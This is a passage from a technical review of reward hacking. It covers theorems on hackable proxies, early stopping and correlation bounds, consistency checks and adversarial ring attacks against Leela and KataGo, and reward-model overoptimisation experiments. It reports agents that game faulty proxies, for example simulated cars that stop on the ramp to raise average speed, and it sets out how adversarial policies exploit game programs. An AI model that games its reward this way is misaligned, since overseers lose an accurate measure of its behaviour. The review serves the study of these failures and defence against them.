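Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small variations remain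 possible. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The condition is demanding partly because a single wrongly ranked pair violates it, even if no optimiser would ever have to choose between the two. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the proxy values each at 1. The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

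### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sum to explain why optimising a proxy often helps the true goal before harming it. The paper treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they differ.

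In two dimensions, suppose the proxy is *y* and the goal is *x* + *y*, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up until it hits a wall at (0, 1), which raises both proxy and goal from 0 to 1. The wall slopes up to the left, so training can raise the proxy further only by sliding along it to a corner at (−2, 2), where the proxy is 2 and the goal is back to 0. Whenever the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, the goal rises until training reaches the first wall. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction and increases the risk that the goal falls.

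This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. At that point, the path has turned so far from the proxy's direction that continuing would lower the value of some goal within angle θ of the proxy. In the example, the arrow has length 1 and the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way up but only 0.45 along the wall, so training stops at the wall, where the goal is highest.

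The rule has to be safe for every goal within the angle, so it can stop when continuing would improve the true goal. If the goal had been *y* − *x*, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, sliding along the wall would have raised it from 1 to 4, but the rule would still have stopped at the same place.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on grid worlds, random environments and decision trees small enough to solve by computer. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the angle was small. The 19.3% figure doesn't estimate how often the fall happens in real systems, because the researchers generated the rewards at random and made the proxies by blending them. They also knew the true reward, so they could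 calculate the angle. The guarantee no longer holds if a designer underestimates the angle.

Even a small difference between the proxy and the true reward can matter a great deal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for reaching the final goal and a twentieth as much for staying at a useful intermediate step. After each success, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can succeed again. Staying at the intermediate step therefore earns more proxy reward on average, so a system that maximises the proxy never goes on to the final goal.

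### Correlated proxies

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that looks good on ordinary outputs but fails under strong selection. A model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time. The true acceptability of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's ordinary outputs, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88. A single answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the highest-scoring of five raises the average to 0.84, but picking the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because the hundred usually include a poor answer. Every error is small, so over-optimising can cause harm without heavy-tailed errors.

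Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved how much protection a correlation gives. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training, and say that reward hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. If *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, then

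gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the average of how many times more likely each outcome has become, weighted by the outcome's probability under the new policy, minus 1.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into *r* times the goal and a remainder uncorrelated with the goal. The remainder has variance 1 − *r*², so a move of size χ² can shift its average by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the goal.

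In the three-answer example, always giving the good answer raises the proxy by 0.97 standard deviations, and the term to subtract is 0.49. The formula then guarantees that the goal rises by at least 0.55 standard deviations, and it actually rises by 1.0. Always giving the poor answer raises the proxy by 1.25, but χ² is 49 and the term to subtract is 3.35, so the formula doesn't guarantee any gain in the goal.

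The bound requires neither independence nor light tails. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' result that a small KL divergence gives no protection under heavy-tailed error. In their construction, one output in *t* moves to a region that originally had probability 1/*t*³. As *t* grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but χ² remains roughly equal to *t*.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the true reward was −73,000 under the base policy and −599,000 after training on the proxy with no penalty. A KL penalty on individual actions brought it back to −73,000, and a chi-squared penalty on both the situations reached and the actions taken improved it to −48,000. A penalty on actions alone doesn't account for how small changes in dosing can add up to very different glucose levels. For a language model, chi-squared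 scored only slightly higher than KL, at 16.9 against 16.8, with a base of 16.4. The reported results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer usually can't observe.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies sufficiently correlated with the goal, rather than a single proxy.

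### How much a proxy would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for a very capable system to maximise that proxy safely. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes. A proxy built from a designer's *k*-bit message contains at most *k* bits of information about the goal. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy would need impractically many bits.

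The result applies to worlds where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless and the present one is much better. An untrained robot that acts at random falls over and does little damage. A supremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world into one of the many worthless states. In such worlds, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

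The result depends heavily on that model of the world and on the assumption that the system knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. It doesn't apply directly to systems that search imperfectly, or to training that scores actions instead of outcomes, such as training a system to imitate people.

### What a designer has to know

Some of these results appear to conflict because they describe different errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising harder can raise the goal forever when the error is independent of the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser raises the score by taking resources from things the designer values, so the error grows as those things shrink. They prove that optimising harder then eventually does unlimited harm. Skalse and colleagues find that almost every proxy is hackable, while Karwowski and colleagues saw the goal rise and then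 fall in fewer than a fifth of their cases. Both findings can hold because one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, but training may never move between those two.

To apply any of the results, a designer needs some knowledge of how the proxy fails.

| Result | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues | How fast large errors become rare compared with large values of the goal, and how errors depend on the goal |
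| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | What the proxy omits, and how its worth changes as it gets scarcer |
| Karwowski and colleagues | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy |

The correlation is the easiest of these to estimate, since a designer can have trusted judges assess a sample of ordinary outputs. The tails are much harder to estimate, because a sample of 16,000 outputs contains almost no information about errors that occur once in a billion, and strong optimisation would find those errors.

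Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know the tail in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the goal. They infer that the strong form is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on optimisation. The uncertainty is real, but the theorems don't establish that default, because they cover particular families of distributions and not knowing which one applies is no evidence that it is the worst. The case for a limit is stronger where mistakes would be irreversible, because a designer could accept the kind of loss that Karwowski and colleagues measured to avoid a collapse.

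## Probing studies: searching for errors in trained game programs

Strong selection makes rare errors important, but a designer still has to find out whether a particular program contains any. In probing studies, researchers leave a trained game program's network unchanged and search for positions it misjudges or an opponent that can beat it.

### What a value network predicts

A value network trained by self-play learns to predict the results of the program's own games, and those results are only a proxy for the true value of a position. Suppose White has a forced win, but it is so hard to find that White wins only 20% of the self-play games from that position and loses the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A network that predicts self-play perfectly will therefore score this winning position at −0.6.

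Training also does little to correct errors in rare positions. If the network predicts a certain win and the game ends in a loss, the squared error is 4, the largest possible. But if such positions make up one in 100,000 of the training data, they add only 0.00004 to the average error, and positions that never come up add nothing.

Self-play can leave these errors in place, even though each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but their experiments show that a real program can be far from that ideal.

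### Scores that ought to match

When a program plays better than any person, nobody can check its scores individually. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead checked whether scores were consistent with each other. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure can be recognised as a mistake without knowing how Argentina will do.

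They applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, which examined 400 positions before giving each score, and that is enough for superhuman play. Scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The last three columns give the share of tests in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount.

| Change to the position | Why the score should stay the same | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
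|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns | Only pawns and castling depend on direction | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | The score already assumes best play | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | The rules treat both colours alike | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

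Large disagreements were rare, but 0.09% of the 200,000 rotated boards is still about 180 boards. That rate is somewhat inflated, because Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the biggest difference. The low rate for swapped sides may be weak evidence of consistency, because Leela probably feeds each position to its network from the viewpoint of the player to move, which would make a position and its swapped version almost the same input.

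Some of the errors affect play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force mate.

More search reduced the disagreements but did not eliminate them. When Leela evaluated a single position, its recommended move changed the score by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of cases. This fell to 0.2% with 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200.

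The failure rate also depends on how researchers choose the boards. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started from 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest disagreements, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the resulting boards had a disagreement above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

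### Learned against hand-written evaluation

Stockfish 15.1 could run with either a small neural network or its old hand-written evaluation, so Fluri and colleagues tested both. They first gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took 81,000 positions per search with the network and 4.1 million with the hand-written evaluation. They then reran the hand-written version with only 81,000 positions per search. The table gives the share of tests with a disagreement above 0.25.

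| Check | Learned, 81,000 positions | Hand-written, 4.1 million | Hand-written, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swapped sides | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Only legal move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the hand-written evaluation appears more consistent because of the extra search. With equal search, it does about as well on two checks and clearly worse on the others. These figures can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning as soon as a win is likely enough, which inflates the differences.

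Later work on Stockfish also suggests that the failures depend on search. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Méndez and colleagues that found deviations from every rule it tested, on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced the deviations at the original depth of 10 half-moves, but also reported that each position has a depth beyond which the deviations disappear. Both this result and the slow decline in Leela's failures make sense if evaluations settle much later in the search for some positions than for others.

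If two scores that should match differ, at least one is wrong, though this doesn't establish which. Matching scores can also be wrong. For example, a bare material count gives a board the same total under any rotation, so it passes a rotation check, but it misjudges fortresses.

A long search that finds no errors puts an upper limit on how common they can be among the positions sampled. If a fraction *p* of positions contains the error, the chance of missing it in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. Leela's scores for swapped sides never differed by more than 0.75 in 400,000 positions, so with 95% confidence, larger differences occur in fewer than about one in 130,000 middlegame positions from master games. This limit assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply to positions that an opponent picks.

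### Language models as chess judges

Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read each position as a line of text and estimated White's advantage. One test paired 500 pawnless positions with rotated copies. Each model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. Stockfish's scores for each pair differed by at most 0.8 of a pawn.

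The models often called the rotated positions illegal, although they were legal, so much of the failure may come from misreading unusual positions rather than misjudging who stands better. Refusals also distort averages taken over pairs with two ordinary scores. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs have two such scores, so a model can look consistent because it answered only a few.

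On the other transformations, such as mirror images and swapped colours, more accurate models were generally more consistent. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. All six models still gave many pairs of positions scores that differed by more than three pawns.

Fixing one inconsistency does not necessarily fix others. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts and checked whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. When they instructed it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, serious violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model trained to pass a particular check could end up passing that check and few others.

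### Training an opponent to win

Consistency checks find wrong scores, but most wrong scores don't lose games. Wang and colleagues looked for errors that lose games of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which combines a value network with Monte Carlo tree search.

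The attacking program began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. A random player almost never beats a strong one, so training started against an early version of KataGo. As the attacker began to win, training moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

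The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used, a player did not score territory that contained enemy stones, even stones that human players would agree to remove as hopeless. These wins are weak evidence of a flaw in KataGo's judgement of positions. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

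They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 *visits* (rounds of tree search) per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures are based on 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

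The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being a strong Go program trained with less computation.

### Rings of stones

The second attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

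The network makes the same error in nearly every position before the capture, as in a chess fortress, so searching a few moves further does not correct the score. Search helps when it reaches the capture in time to save the ring, which is consistent with the attacker's falling win rate.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for a ring and for an almost identical position in which one different stone broke the ring. The signals were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results locate the error within the network without explaining why it occurs.

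Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. In separate work that Wang and colleagues cite, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits.

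People could use the method more widely than the attacking program could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the trap unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used ring attacks to beat several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

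### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which an opponent was setting up the ring trap. This is a form of *adversarial training*, or training a system on the cases an attacker exploits. The training worked against the original attacker. The May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's results page.

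But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did the same to later versions and tried two more repairs. The first was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the updated KataGo. The second was to use a different type of network. Each row below gives the result for an attacker trained against the version named in that row.

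| Program | Repair | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Also practice from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Practice against nine successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
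| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows cannot be read as a trend because the attackers had different amounts of training. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The repairs thus made KataGo harder to beat but did not teach it to handle rings in general. The successful attacks vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find every version about equally easy to defend against.

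KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human level but also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same tendencies, but they did not test a program trained in another way.

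They also found the *gift attack*, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocks the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search. A commenter in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board* compared the attack to the horizon effect. That explanation fits the gift attack better than it fits the ring attacks that still work at 65,536 visits.

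The nine-round experiment shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against the final program, and its win rate stalled at 4% when the program used 4,096 visits. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same program, even at 65,536 visits. Someone who had run only the first test might have wrongly concluded that the program was nearly safe with enough search.

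Defending against a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, but that building one would require faster ways to find attacks.

### Developments since 2024

KataGo's training has continued, and volunteers contributed a new, very strong large network in April 2026. Tseng and colleagues measured win rates only up to the May 2024 network, so their results do not show whether the newer one still has the weakness.

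Indirect evidence comes from a match in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he began each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game he avoided fights and built up secure territory. Shin needed a two-stone start to win with ordinary strong play, whereas Pelrine, an expert who knew the trap, could give KataGo nine stones and win.

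In August the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese account of the broadcast, reports that he described messy play that wears the program down, even when the program starts nine stones ahead. The description fits the earlier ring attacks, which Ke may have been referring to, and is not a test of a current network.

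*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations where game-playing agents fail, without training an attacker. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searches for failures in models that generate chess moves. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. Anyone can confirm an illegal reply from the rules, so the test doesn't require a correct score or a finished game.

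### Do these positions matter?

A natural objection is that nobody plays like this. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it heavily, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. A ring will seldom mislead someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. The rotated chess boards in Fluri and colleagues' tests were also artificial.

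The objection doesn't apply to the other three chess checks, which used positions from master games. In Go, it holds for rings that occur by chance, but an opponent can also create one on purpose. After Wang and colleagues published their games, other people learned to do this, so past results from ordinary play no longer indicated how often KataGo would lose this way.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attacks, contrasts two possibilities for how much else is wrong with KataGo. The program might have almost the right concepts, with one or two faults that more training could remove, or it might misjudge so many kinds of position that a new attack always exists. The results lie between these. Most of the reliable attacks belong to one family, which uses rings, and this is better than if each attack had exposed a new weakness. But about 17 months of training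 on examples from that family had not removed the weakness by May 2024.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their experiments show that a program can be far stronger than any person in ordinary games and still have a weakness that an amateur would not have, but they cannot show how many other programs have one.

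## Training experiments: measuring the proxy and the goal together

Researchers found KataGo's weakness against rings of stones after it had developed, so their experiments couldn't show how that happened. In a training experiment, researchers train a system only on the proxy and plot its proxy score against a more trusted score that represents the goal. If the goal score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising, the system has *overoptimised* the proxy. Researchers can then change one thing at a time, such as the size of the model or the amount of data, and see when the two scores diverge.

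### Larger networks and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. The tasks were driving a few cars among others that behave like human drivers, tightening or relaxing social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy by reinforcement learning, then scored the agents on a separate true reward.

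| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
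| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 20 metres per second, and merging slows them to 18 while the merging car travels at 10. The average speed is then about 17.6. If the merging car instead stops and never reaches its destination, the others stay at 20 and the average rises to about 19.

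Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*, a level of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. The behaviour of the smaller networks gave little sign of the jump, so the researchers also tested automatic detectors.

The experiments varied the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks are not always more capable, so the experiments also varied three other factors. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with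 that proxy, so a proxy that works under one kind of increase in capability can still fail under another.

The proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including ones where training on the proxy did harm. The correlation was usually lower for trained agents than for agents near the start of training. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, which weakens as a system moves away from the base policy.

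Whether a drop in true reward counts as a failure depends on how the true reward is defined, and the definition in the insulin task is debatable. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because the treatment used more insulin, and their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Many patients would prefer the treatment favoured by the proxy. The researchers also designed the proxies to be faulty, so the five failures out of nine are weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

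### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation in a language model takes a very large number of human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* reward model. A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. They set a tenth aside for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

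They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating *n* answers with the language model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, described earlier. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of samples:

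KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fit the gold score *R*:

Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is 0 for the starting model, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. α describes the initial gain, and β describes the loss that builds up as *d* grows. Both values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

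Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit best, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples.

### Reading one curve

Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 (values invented to keep the arithmetic simple).

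| Samples *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, which is 2 here and corresponds to about 150 samples and a gold score of 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. After the peak, the score falls slowly. Taking 400 times as many samples loses about a third of the gain, and the score would return to zero only at about 24 million samples. On a curve like this, overshooting the peak by a factor of ten mainly wastes computation.

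Meanwhile the proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to *d*. If it rises by 1 for each unit of *d*, it is 2 when the gold score peaks at 0.8, a gap of 1.2. Gao and colleagues relate the parts of this gap to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy's slope exceeds α by 0.2, which over a distance of 2 accounts for 0.4 of the gap, and they interpret this part as regressional. The β term accounts for the other 0.8, which they attribute mostly to extremal failure, where the answers move outside the range on which the reward model was trained.

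Their reason is that the gold score eventually falls, and noise like that in the employer's test can't cause a fall. The exact split is less certain, because Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments. They also think their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

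In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak is 0.74, at *d* = 7.4. Lowering β to 0.08 raises the peak to 1.25 and more than doubles the distance at which it occurs. Using larger reward models had a similar effect, since α stayed nearly the same while β fell smoothly with size.

### What moves the peak

More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training for four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

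The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than the traffic experiments might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. In the traffic experiments, Pan and colleagues' larger networks learned strategies that the smaller ones did not, such as stopping on the ramp. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a size threshold above which new strategies appear.

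Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a developer can't apply a safe KL limit found for one method to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

A penalty on KL divergence made training settle closer to the starting model, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The effect was like stopping training early, which Karwowski and colleagues' rule is designed to do. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could depend heavily on the training settings.

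Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model several times during training. If α and β stay the same in each of *k* rounds and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. In the example with β = 0.1 and *d* = 7.4, four rounds would add about 1.0. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and they expect the prediction to fail once the rounds are short enough.

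### The gold score is also a proxy

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows which answer the proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
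| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 samples, the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, as in the averaged curves. Scores for a single question are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. But the example does show that the gold model also makes mistakes, because it gives its highest score to the pothole when the answer to the riddle is a sponge.

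The curves therefore measure how far the scores of two reward models diverge. If both models make the same mistake, the gold score will not show the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying to real settings, and that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between human judgements and what people really want.

### Later tests of the curve

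The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust a language model directly on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether Gao and colleagues' formula applies to them. The goal score was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than for either formula. Longer answers are a common way of inflating scores, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

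Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. A fraction *p* of all the answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

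σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

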